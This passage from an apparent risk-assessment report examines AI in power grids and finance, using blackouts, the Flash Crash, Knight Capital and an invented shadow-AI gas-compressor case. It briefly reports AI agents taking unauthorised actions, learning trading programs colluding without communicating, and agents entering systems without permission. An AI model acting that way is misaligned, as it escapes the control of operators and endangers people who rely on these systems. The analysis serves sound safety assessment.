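| 8 MW | 261 MW | 12% |
| 4 MW | 271 MW | 29% |

The more accurate forecast leaves this operator more exposed in the storm, because the operator responded to the better accuracy by raising the flow. An assessor should therefore ask how accurate a forecast is in unusual weather and whether the operator reduced its margins after adopting it.

### What runs in control rooms now

ERCOT defines machine learning as systems that learn from data without explicit programming. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a presentation from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes AI as a broader category that includes the if-then expert systems the power industry used in the 1980s. The table covers only machine learning. It also draws on *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and on *Exploring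 AI to support smarter grid management*, in which Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a California pilot.

| Function | Example | Status | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | ERCOT: battery charge and large flexible loads | Live | Informs operators |
| Outage planning | California ISO: checks on maintenance requests | Pilot | Recommends |
| Alarm sorting | EPRI: aLLarMa. National Laboratory of the Rockies: SEA-IT | Demonstrations | Explain alarms and suggest actions |
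| Security assessment | National Laboratory of the Rockies: eGridGPT. EPRI: Raphson | Research | Run simulations and report results |
| Dispatch advice | ERCOT: language models that suggest emergency actions | Proposed | Would recommend |
| Protection | EPRI: an agent that studies relays | Research | Checks and updates settings in engineering tools |
| Direct control | Kroposki: more automation, especially in emergencies | Proposed | Not specified |

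ERCOT's forecasts are the clearest example of machine learning in live use. One tool predicts how much energy Texas batteries hold, and another predicts consumption by large flexible loads, customers that can cut their demand quickly. Every hour, both tools produce forecasts for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. Each averages the results of seven kinds of model, and ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

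ERCOT also lists a detector of abnormal market prices among its current uses, but describes the tool as still in development. It would look for errors in the input data for the program that tells power stations how much to produce. Existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months. In this case, machine learning could reduce a risk that conventional automation already creates.

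In California, the pilot uses a language model to find anomalies in maintenance requests and recommend next steps. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that operators will still make the final decision. Testers started with four separate agents in July 2025 and hoped to integrate the tool by December, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still calls it a pilot. But a mistake could matter, because operators use these requests to work out which lines will be available. If the tool overlooked a planned outage on one of three lines into a city, the next day's security test would be run as if that line were available.

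Alarm tools affect the operator's immediate decisions more directly. Kroposki describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, which leave one person 3.6 seconds for each. SEA-IT groups the alarms, runs simulations and proposes actions, such as changing the output of power stations, for the operator to accept or reject. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this would be about level 5, where the system acts if a person approves. The operator gets a much shorter list but needs another way to find out what the tool omitted.

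EPRI claims that aLLarMa eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, by keeping operational data separate from the language model. This separation may prevent invented readings, but it would not help if a sensor were wrong or if a badly worded question led the tool to report on the wrong substation.

None of these tools acts on the grid without a human, though conventional automation does so constantly. Relays trip lines in a fraction of a second, and control programs adjust generators every few seconds. Two publications suggest that operators were adopting AI slowly. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the largest US grid operator, predicted that the technology would take time to reach its potential, and ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024) described automated decision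 support as being at the research and scoping stage.

This evidence covers control rooms much better than the equipment outside them. ERCOT alone deals with about 1,250 generating units, and its paper does not describe the software their owners use. One battery with a learned controller would have little effect on the grid, but several hundred with the same controller could all charge or discharge at once.

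### The alarms that failed in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable. At the utility FirstEnergy, the program that alerted operators to changes on their grid had failed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
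| 13:31 | A generator at FirstEnergy's Eastlake plant shuts down |
| About 14:14 | The alarm program stops working |
| 14:41 | The main server running the program fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree at 44% of its rating |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree at 88% of its rating |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree at 93% of its rating |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the wider cascade begins |
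| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over |

The alarm program failed without alerting anyone, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When the main server went down, the stalled program moved to the backup server, which also failed, a common-mode failure. Computer staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the operators that the alarms were not working. Neighbouring companies telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because their own screens showed nothing unusual.

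The regional coordinator should have been a second line of defence, but its software for estimating the state of the grid was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had fixed a data problem and forgotten to turn the software's automatic runs back on.

The first three lines failed while carrying less than their rated power because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. A security test would have used those ratings as the lines' limits. Their loss pushed more power onto the Sammis–Star line, and a relay disconnected it because the heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, losing this line closed the main path into northern Ohio from the east and overloaded lines in adjacent areas.

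FirstEnergy had about an hour from the first contact between a power line and a tree to the cascade. Investigators found that the utility could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The alarm failure deprived the operators of most of the hour they had to shed load, though it did not cause the lines to touch trees.

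The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the alarm failure in the August 2003 blackout to a bug in about four million lines of ordinary computer code, so this was not an AI accident. According to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, a FirstEnergy spokesman said the bug had never appeared before that day and took weeks to find. NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, does not blame the software either. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and omissions of organisations and people.

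NERC is right that FirstEnergy could have cut its trees and trained its staff to handle a loss of alarms. The case is still relevant to AI alarm tools, because the failure of an advisory program that controlled no equipment took away the operators' chance to act. An AI tool that read from the same alarm program would have failed too, but one that compared line measurements from a separate source might have detected the three line outages. A simple timer that sounds when the alarm program stops responding would also have helped, without machine learning.

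### The voltage cascade of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the 49-member official inquiry, describes a cascade in which voltages rose too high, which had never happened before on European grids.

Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects voltage. Voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment supplies it. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows through them.

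Earlier that day, power flows had begun to oscillate between regions. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations. Staff had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use.

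Generators could not make up the difference. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required and faced no economic penalty. Spain also allowed voltages up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

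| Time | Generation lost in Spain | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | 1,082 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | 2,010 MW |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later all their alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected.

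The automatic defences then shed load, as they were designed to do when frequency falls. This could not stop an overvoltage, because disconnecting customers leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Larger reserves would not have helped either, because continental Europe holds enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, and the first three losses totalled only 2,010 MW.

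The inquiry into the April 2025 blackout does not list AI among the causes. The trade publication Digital Substation calls the event a systemic failure of voltage management, though several of the causes were also technical settings that engineers could have chosen differently. The inquiry's summary on ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page recommends remedies that are already available, such as better voltage control and monitoring.

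Advice from an AI could have been useful early on. The first large voltage swings came at about 10:30, so a tool that warned of the shrinking margin would have given operators up to two hours to reconnect reactors. The links to France and Morocco opened 24 seconds after the first large group of generators tripped. No operator could have checked a recommendation and acted on it in that time, so the final defence had to be automatic.

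Machine learning would also have been at a serious disadvantage, because past European blackouts included no cascade of this kind to train a model on. Engineers could have added simulated examples, but only if they had thought of the possibility and their simulator had used the generators' actual protection settings. The inquiry found that many of those settings did not match the rules or the system's needs.

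### Why the largest blackouts matter most

Most blackouts are small, but very large ones are much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. In 2004 Benjamin Carreras and colleagues analysed North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that blackouts became less frequent only slowly as size increased, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

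A later analysis by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman fitted a power law to the number of customers affected in US blackouts from 1984 to 2002. For blackouts that affected more than $x_0$ customers, about 230,000 in their fit, the share that affected more than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}, \qquad a \approx 1.3$$

With this value, blackouts ten times as large are about 20 times as rare. Among blackouts above the threshold, the largest 1% would account for about 35% of affected customers. An AI tool that prevented many small outages but made huge ones slightly more likely could leave the public worse off even as the operator's ordinary reliability figures improved.

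The exact share is uncertain because only a few dozen blackouts were large enough to enter the fit. If $a$ were 1.6, which is within the margin of error, the share would be about 18%. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out distributions with thinner tails. Blackout size also has an upper limit, since no blackout can affect more customers than the grid has.

Carreras and colleagues proposed that the heavy tail arises because operators push the grid towards its limits as demand grows and owners seek full use of their equipment. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the grid, and then operators push it towards its limits again. If this is right, tools that let more power through the same lines, including forecasting tools, may use up the safety they create, as in the example of the 261 MW and 271 MW plans. The blackout records fit this explanation but don't prove it, since ordinary storms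 that damage many lines at once could also produce a heavy tail.

### Controllers in unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have tested learned controllers in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. In 2020 the French grid operator RTE ran a competition in which programs kept a simulated network running by switching connections and adjusting generators. In one track an opponent disconnected lines without warning, and in another the share of renewable energy changed. Many strong entries combined learning with conventional checks, such as acting only when a line neared its limit and simulating an action before taking it.

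These checks would be useful in a real control room, but their value depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator included an Ohio line's rated capacity but not the height of the trees under it, the checks would pass an action that the real line could not withstand. Good results against random line failures are therefore encouraging evidence that a system can handle such failures, but much weaker evidence that it can handle wrong data or a new kind of cascade.

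The Texas winter storm of February 2021 went beyond what had been planned for. Demand reached 69 GW, compared with the typical winter peak of 57 GW and extreme peak of 67 GW given by Kroposki, while the cold also disabled power stations. A forecasting model trained on milder winters might have been excellent every year until then. ERCOT's use of a separate model for extreme weather is a sensible response, although such a model has few extreme days to learn from.

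### When everyone uses the same forecast

A large grid benefits when different regions make different mistakes. Suppose ten regions each expect 10 GW of demand, and each has a typical forecast error of 0.4 GW. If $\sigma$ is the typical error of one region, $n$ the number of regions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical error for the whole grid is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

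| Correlation between regions' errors | Typical error for the whole grid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 GW |
| 0.5 | 3.0 GW |
| 1 | 4.0 GW |

If all the regions bought their forecasts from one supplier, their errors could become more correlated without any region's forecast becoming less accurate, so no control room would notice the change in its own accuracy figures. Together, the regions would need up to three times the reserve, and they could no longer count on borrowing power from each other because they would all be short at the same time.

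Neighbouring regions already have the same weather and often use the same public weather forecasts. A shared model could reduce the total error if it were accurate enough, but in this example it would have to cut each region's error by about two-thirds to offset a rise in correlation from 0 to 1. ERCOT averages seven kinds of model, but this gives only partial protection, because models that learn from the same history can all fail to predict the same unprecedented event.

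### What stands between an AI error and a blackout

Reserves protect well against a bad forecast if they are large enough and can reach the region that needs them. If a forecast is 2 GW too low and the operator has 3 GW of reserves in the right places, customers will notice nothing. In the three-line example, though, a spare power station on the far side of the lines would not help, because its electricity would have to travel over the same overloaded lines.

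Relays protect equipment even if every computer in the control room is wrong. They saved lines and generators from damage in both blackouts, so operators could restore power within hours or days instead of waiting months for new transformers. But each relay responds to local measurements, and a disconnection that protects one machine can overload or destabilise the rest of the grid. Operators who rely on relays to contain an AI error should simulate what happens after the relays act.

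Manual procedures are the most flexible protection but also the slowest. FirstEnergy's operators had time to cut power to part of Cleveland but did not know that they needed to. Spanish operators knew that voltage was a problem but could not reconnect the remaining reactors in time. A grid operator that introduces AI should therefore know how people would discover that the AI had failed and how long they would need to replace it. ERCOT has warned that few of its staff are ready to develop machine learning tools, which suggests that diagnosing a faulty one could take a while.

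The harm also depends on how long the power stays off. Digital Substation reports that Portugal restored its supply in 12 hours and Spain in 16. A much longer outage, or one in severe weather, would be far more dangerous. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 storm, in which many homes lost power for days in freezing temperatures. If an AI error only triggered a blackout, the usual means of recovery would still work, but if it also corrupted the operators' information about the grid during the restart, the power could stay off much longer. Crews should therefore be able to restart the grid with the AI switched off, and should practise doing so.

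## Automated trading and AI in finance

Financial firms let computers act without human approval long before modern AI. Two of the best-documented failures of automated trading happened in the United States in 2010 and 2012. The 2010 failure spread through the whole stock market within minutes. The 2012 failure nearly destroyed the firm that caused it but did little lasting harm to anyone else.

### The Flash Crash

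On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and then partly recovered to close 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff at the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

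Worries about European government debt had already unsettled traders that day. By 14:30, standing orders to buy E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, had fallen to $2.65 billion from nearly $6 billion in the morning. At 14:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the company used an algorithm that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the same trader had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

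High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. From 14:41 they sold them again, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Because the fund's algorithm followed volume, this trading made it sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

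Buy orders for E-Minis eventually shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Large price moves had automatically paused many firms' systems, and some firms stopped trading altogether. Each had a sensible reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders as low as one cent, which market makers had posted without expecting to trade at that price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by about 15:00.

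Researchers and traders still dispute what caused the crash. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that more than half of the fund's order was executed while the market was rising. The regulators' figures support this, since the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused. But it sold those contracts, worth about $1.9 billion, while the market was running out of buyers, so the order could still have contributed to the crash.

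In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made selling pressure look greater than it was. He pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched off his program several minutes before the trading pause, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who studied the order data, thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in 2017 that high-frequency traders had managed their holdings during the crash much as they did on other days. If so, the crash did not require any program to malfunction, because programs that were harmless in a normal market became dangerous when there were too few buyers.

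### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose five trading models follow the same rule, and each sells $10 million of shares for every 1% the price fell in the previous minute. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. If bad news lowers the price by 2%, the models sell $100 million in total, which lowers it by another 1%. They sell $50 million in the next minute, and each later round of selling is half the size of the one before. But if half of the usual buyers have left, $50 million of sales is enough to lower the price by 1%. The first $100 million of sales then lowers the price by 2%, so the models sell another $100 million every minute and the price keeps falling.

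| | Usual buyers | Half the buyers gone |
|---|---|---|
| First fall, from the news | 2% | 2% |
| Fall in minute 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Fall in minute 2 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Fall in minute 3 | 0.25% | 2% |
| Total if nothing intervenes | 4% | Keeps falling |

Let $n$ be the number of models, $s$ the amount each sells per 1% fall, and $k$ the percentage fall that each dollar of sales causes. If the first fall is $F_0$, the total is

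$$F = \frac{F_0}{1 - nsk} \qquad \text{when } nsk < 1$$

When $nsk$ reaches 1, each round of selling causes a price fall at least as large as the last one. Doubling the number of models has the same effect as losing half the buyers. A firm can test its own model carefully and still not know $n$, because it can't see how many competitors use a similar one.

Variety among the models helps limit the fall. If one of the five bought when the price fell instead of selling, the decline in the thin market would stop at 5%.

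### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its accident began with a routine software release to prepare its order router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the function.

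A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, because Knight didn't require a second person to review it. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it could no longer detect that they had been filled.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

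Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed such messages as alerts. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, an automatic cutoff would have acted in about a second. During the emergency, staff also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

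Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. Other traders gained or lost from the distorted prices, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, but the rest of the market kept working. Knight and those investors absorbed the loss. The outcome might have been worse on a day like 6 May 2010, when buyers were already scarce.

Errors of this kind could become more common if firms have to change their software more often. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank of England expects financial firms to need more frequent updates as AI improves, largely because of cyber threats, and warned in July 2026 that the updates could themselves cause disruption.

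### Which positions could do the most harm

Finance could endanger lives if, for days, people could not pay for food or employers could not pay wages. A fall in share prices, even a very large one, is a less direct danger and is not by itself a catastrophic accident, because no essential service stops. The best-known financial accidents come from trading, but the worst ones may be possible in payment systems.

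| Position | What a failure could do | What is known about AI there | What can happen without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firms | Move prices and bankrupt the firm | Investors use newer AI mostly for research | Conventional programs trade within preset limits |
| Clearing houses | Leave many firms short of cash at once | Established statistical models; newer AI is poorly documented | Calculations of how much cash members owe |
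| Payment systems | Stop wages, bills and purchases | Simulations and trials | Routine settlement under fixed rules |
| Large banks | Cut off customers and credit, and pass on losses | Fraud detection, customer service and back-office work | Actions within restrictions that the bank sets |
| Retail services | Lock out customers or speed up a bank run | Early consumer agents | Whatever the customer and bank permit |

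A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. In return, it collects deposits called margin, and asks for more when prices become volatile. Robinhood's chief executive told Congress that early on 28 January 2021, during the surge in GameStop shares, the main US clearing house for shares sent the broker an automated notice that its deposit was about $3 billion short. Robinhood restricted its customers from buying several stocks. A formula had produced the demand, but people at the clearing house decided later that morning to waive a charge of more than $2.2 billion, which had made up most of the shortfall. An AI model that set margin could therefore have a lot of power over trading without placing a trade, especially if nobody had time to question its figures.

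Published work on AI agents in payments is mostly experimental. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested ChatGPT's reasoning model on simulated tasks in managing a bank's cash during the day. Finextra's *AI agents ace cash management tasks* reports that the model performed key tasks well without special training, and *From prompts to payments* describes it referring unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to people.

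These results are encouraging for a single bank, but several careful agents could still cause gridlock. If bank A's agent waits for money from B before paying C, B's agent waits for money from C before paying A, and C's agent waits for money from A before paying B, none of them pays.

AI also serves as an advisory tool in payments. The Bank of England and the BIS tested whether AI could spot criminal networks in retail payments, and Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud* reports promising results but also several limitations. A tool that only flags payments for investigation can do much less damage than one that can block them.

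A fault introduced by earlier software changes stopped Britain's system for large payments between banks for about nine hours on 20 October 2014. The outage delayed house purchases, but the day's payments went through that evening. A fault that corrupted the records of who had paid whom could take much longer to repair.

Retail customers can also endanger banks by moving their money faster. Depositors using only phones and computers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed it. If millions of people told AI agents to move their savings at the first sign of trouble, a bank might have only minutes to respond to a false rumour.

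### What regulators concluded in 2026

British regulators became more worried during 2026, although they still saw little use of AI agents where it would matter most. In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly. In June she warned that agents could make markets more volatile if they all responded the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

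The Bank's Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view in November, judging that agents still had a limited role in systemically important functions, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. Its main concern was that wider use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. Agents already have some authority at 46% of the firms that completed the October survey, where they could act within defined restrictions, although very few firms reported broad autonomy.

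Traders seem to agree that the change is not imminent. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this. A market can also be highly automated without agents, as it was in 2010, so the committee's finding is good evidence about new kinds of AI but doesn't mean that people approve most trades.

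Much of the official concern about AI in finance is about investment in AI rather than accidents caused by AI systems. The European Central Bank's November review, for example, focuses on high share prices and debt-funded investment in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). A collapse in AI companies' shares could cause a severe recession without any AI system failing, so an assessor should not count it as accident risk from deployment.

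In non-binding proposals published in June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators internationally, warned that AI agents could take unauthorised actions or disrupt connected systems before staff noticed. It asked firms to set clear boundaries and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain value, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

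Approval thresholds work well against a single huge mistaken payment, but they would not have stopped Knight, whose trades averaged about 100 shares each. Firms also need an automatic limit on the total across all transactions. Breeden said in June that relying on a person to check every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic.

### Do AI traders herd?

Traders herd when they copy others and ignore their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested whether language models do this, using a task earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. Each trader in turn received a private, imperfect clue about an asset's value, saw the earlier trades and the current price, and then chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the basic version, a rational trader should follow the private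 clue, because the price already reflects what earlier traders knew.

The models herded less than the people had. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore reduce bubbles in which investors copy each other. But the models could also be induced to herd by instructions to maximise profit in a setting where following the crowd was rational. They also showed some human biases.

The study is good evidence against the claim that AI traders must herd, but much weaker evidence that they would act independently in a real market, because the experiment gave each trader its own clue. Suppose ten models each have a clue that is right 70% of the time. If the clues are independent, about three models will usually be wrong, and the other seven will trade against them. If all ten read the same news report in the same way, there is a 30% chance that all ten will be wrong. A test for herding would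 not detect this, because none of the models copied another.

Other simulations give more reason for concern. Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models closely followed the strategies in their instructions, and warned that similar prompts could lead many of them to act alike. Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed that trading programs that learn by trial and error can come to collude without communicating. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, raised concerns about volatility and collusion in November 2026 and said that agents could threaten the supply of liquidity.

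There is little evidence from real markets about whether AI traders herd. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds took more than a year. Such frequent trading leaves less time to notice a mistake that many funds share, but it doesn't show that the funds are herding.

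BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) may fill part of the gap. The BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank are having language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, comparing them with rule-based programs and looking for what makes the models act alike under stress. The most useful test would vary how many agents use the same model and how much of their information is the same.

### Which protections act in time

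| Protection | When it acts | What it can stop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Before an order leaves the firm | One firm's runaway program | Many firms selling within their limits |
| Trading pauses | Within seconds or minutes | A fall on the exchanges they cover | Margin calls, payments and withdrawals |
| Capital and margin | Already in place | One firm's losses bankrupting others | Outages and wrong payments |
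| Central bank support | Usually hours or days | A shortage of cash, or forced sales in some markets | Faulty software and corrupted records |

Order limits are the quickest safeguard. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset limits. The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under it. A supervisor would have done better to send test orders above Knight's $2 million limit and see whether the system stopped them. Asking only whether the limit existed would have given false reassurance.

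Trading pauses also have a good record, because they give people or programs that had withdrawn time to return. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading in 2010 worked. The market-wide circuit breaker for shares never activated, because it required a 10% fall and the Dow fell by about 9%. US regulators have since lowered the first threshold to 7%, measured on the S&P 500, and added price limits for individual shares.

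A badly designed trading pause can worsen market disruption. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in US shares and funds made it hard to work out what some funds were worth. Breeden has raised the idea of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for AI agents. These would need to allow for agents halfway through a set of trades, since stopping them could leave a firm with large positions it had meant to offset.

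Central banks can end a spiral of forced selling that private firms can't, but they need time to recognise it. In September 2022, falling prices for British government bonds forced many pension funds with similar strategies to sell bonds to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England stepped in five days after the budget that set off the fall and bought about £19 billion of bonds. That spiral took only days even with people running the funds. If AI agents compressed it into an hour, the Bank would probably have to decide in advance what to buy and when.

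Trading pauses do not protect clearing or payments. When shares stop trading, firms may still owe margin, and they can't sell those shares to raise it. Stopping an entire payment system can cause the harm its operator wants to avoid. The operator therefore needs a way to hold one bank's or one agent's payments while everyone else's continue. It also needs a clean set of records from which to restart.

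## AI that reaches critical systems without a decision to deploy it

Knight Capital had chosen to trade automatically, but it didn't know that a long-abandoned function was still live on its servers. Operators of critical systems can likewise depend on AI they never chose to install. An employee may use a public chatbot, or a supplier may add AI in a software update. Programmers may use AI to write the code that runs the equipment. Many operators may also rely on the same cloud or model company without knowing it. An AI agent can enter a system from outside without permission. Data centres can disturb the electricity grid even if the grid's operator uses no AI.

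These six routes weaken the case for calm, because most of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as procurement rules and trials, apply only when an organisation decides to deploy AI.

### From a chatbot question to a changed setting

Thapa and colleagues define shadow AI as the unapproved or undocumented use of AI in an organisation's work, without risk assessment, security review or logging. In critical infrastructure, it could include asking a public chatbot for help with troubleshooting. The following invented case shows how such a question can lead to a change in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

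A gas company has a compressor that keeps shutting down because its vibration reaches the limit of 7 millimetres a second. A maintenance engineer suspects that the limit is too strict. The manual is at another site, so she asks a chatbot on her phone, which gives 11 as the normal limit. That is right for a larger machine but too high for this one. She fills in a change request and describes the new value as the manufacturer's, which she believes it is. Her supervisor, who has 15 other requests to approve, signs it. A technician enters the new limit into the controller, and the shutdowns stop. The company then makes the same change to 11 more compressors. The next winter, a bearing starts to fail in one of them. Vibration reaches 9, which is below the new limit, so the machine runs until it breaks. The other compressors have the same limit, and a cold spell would strain all of them just when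 customers most need gas.

The chatbot only made a suggestion and was never connected to the company's network, but people introduced its error into 12 controllers.

An adoption survey would have missed the change, because the manager who answered for the company would not have known about the engineer's question. A survey of workers would at most have counted her as one more AI user. The chatbot's owner has a record of the question, and the gas company has a record of the setting. Adding a field to the change form for the source of each new value would connect the two records and take almost no effort.

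Something similar happened at Amazon in March 2026, though it affected an online shop rather than a gas supply. Amazon says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems let the mistake affect more than it should have. Amazon encourages its engineers to use such tools, so this was not shadow AI, but the error reached a live system in much the same way.

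The shadow AI cases that become public tend to be data leaks. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, which helps flood victims in Australia, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows of applicants' information to ChatGPT without permission. There seems to be no reliable public count of how often staff at critical operators use unapproved AI for technical work, or how often the answers change equipment. The lack of known accidents is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator who found a wrong setting might never ask whether it came from a chatbot. Network logs would not show this if the engineer used her own phone. An anonymous staff survey would probably find more cases.

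### AI features in a supplier's update

An operator might review a controller before buying it, then receive an AI feature years later in a routine update. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other American and foreign agencies, warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. For example, suppliers are adding models that predict grid frequency, and some modern controllers run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads.

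An organisation can acquire AI software through an update to something else. The best-documented case comes from ordinary computing. In 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that an update to its Edge browser had mistakenly installed a component for its Copilot chatbot on some Windows machines, and administrators found it on servers too. Microsoft said the component ran no code and collected no data.

CISA advises operators to put several protections into their contracts:

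- The supplier gives explicit details of AI features and lists the software components in its product, including where any AI models are hosted.
- The supplier tells the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The operator controls the conditions under which AI features are on or off.

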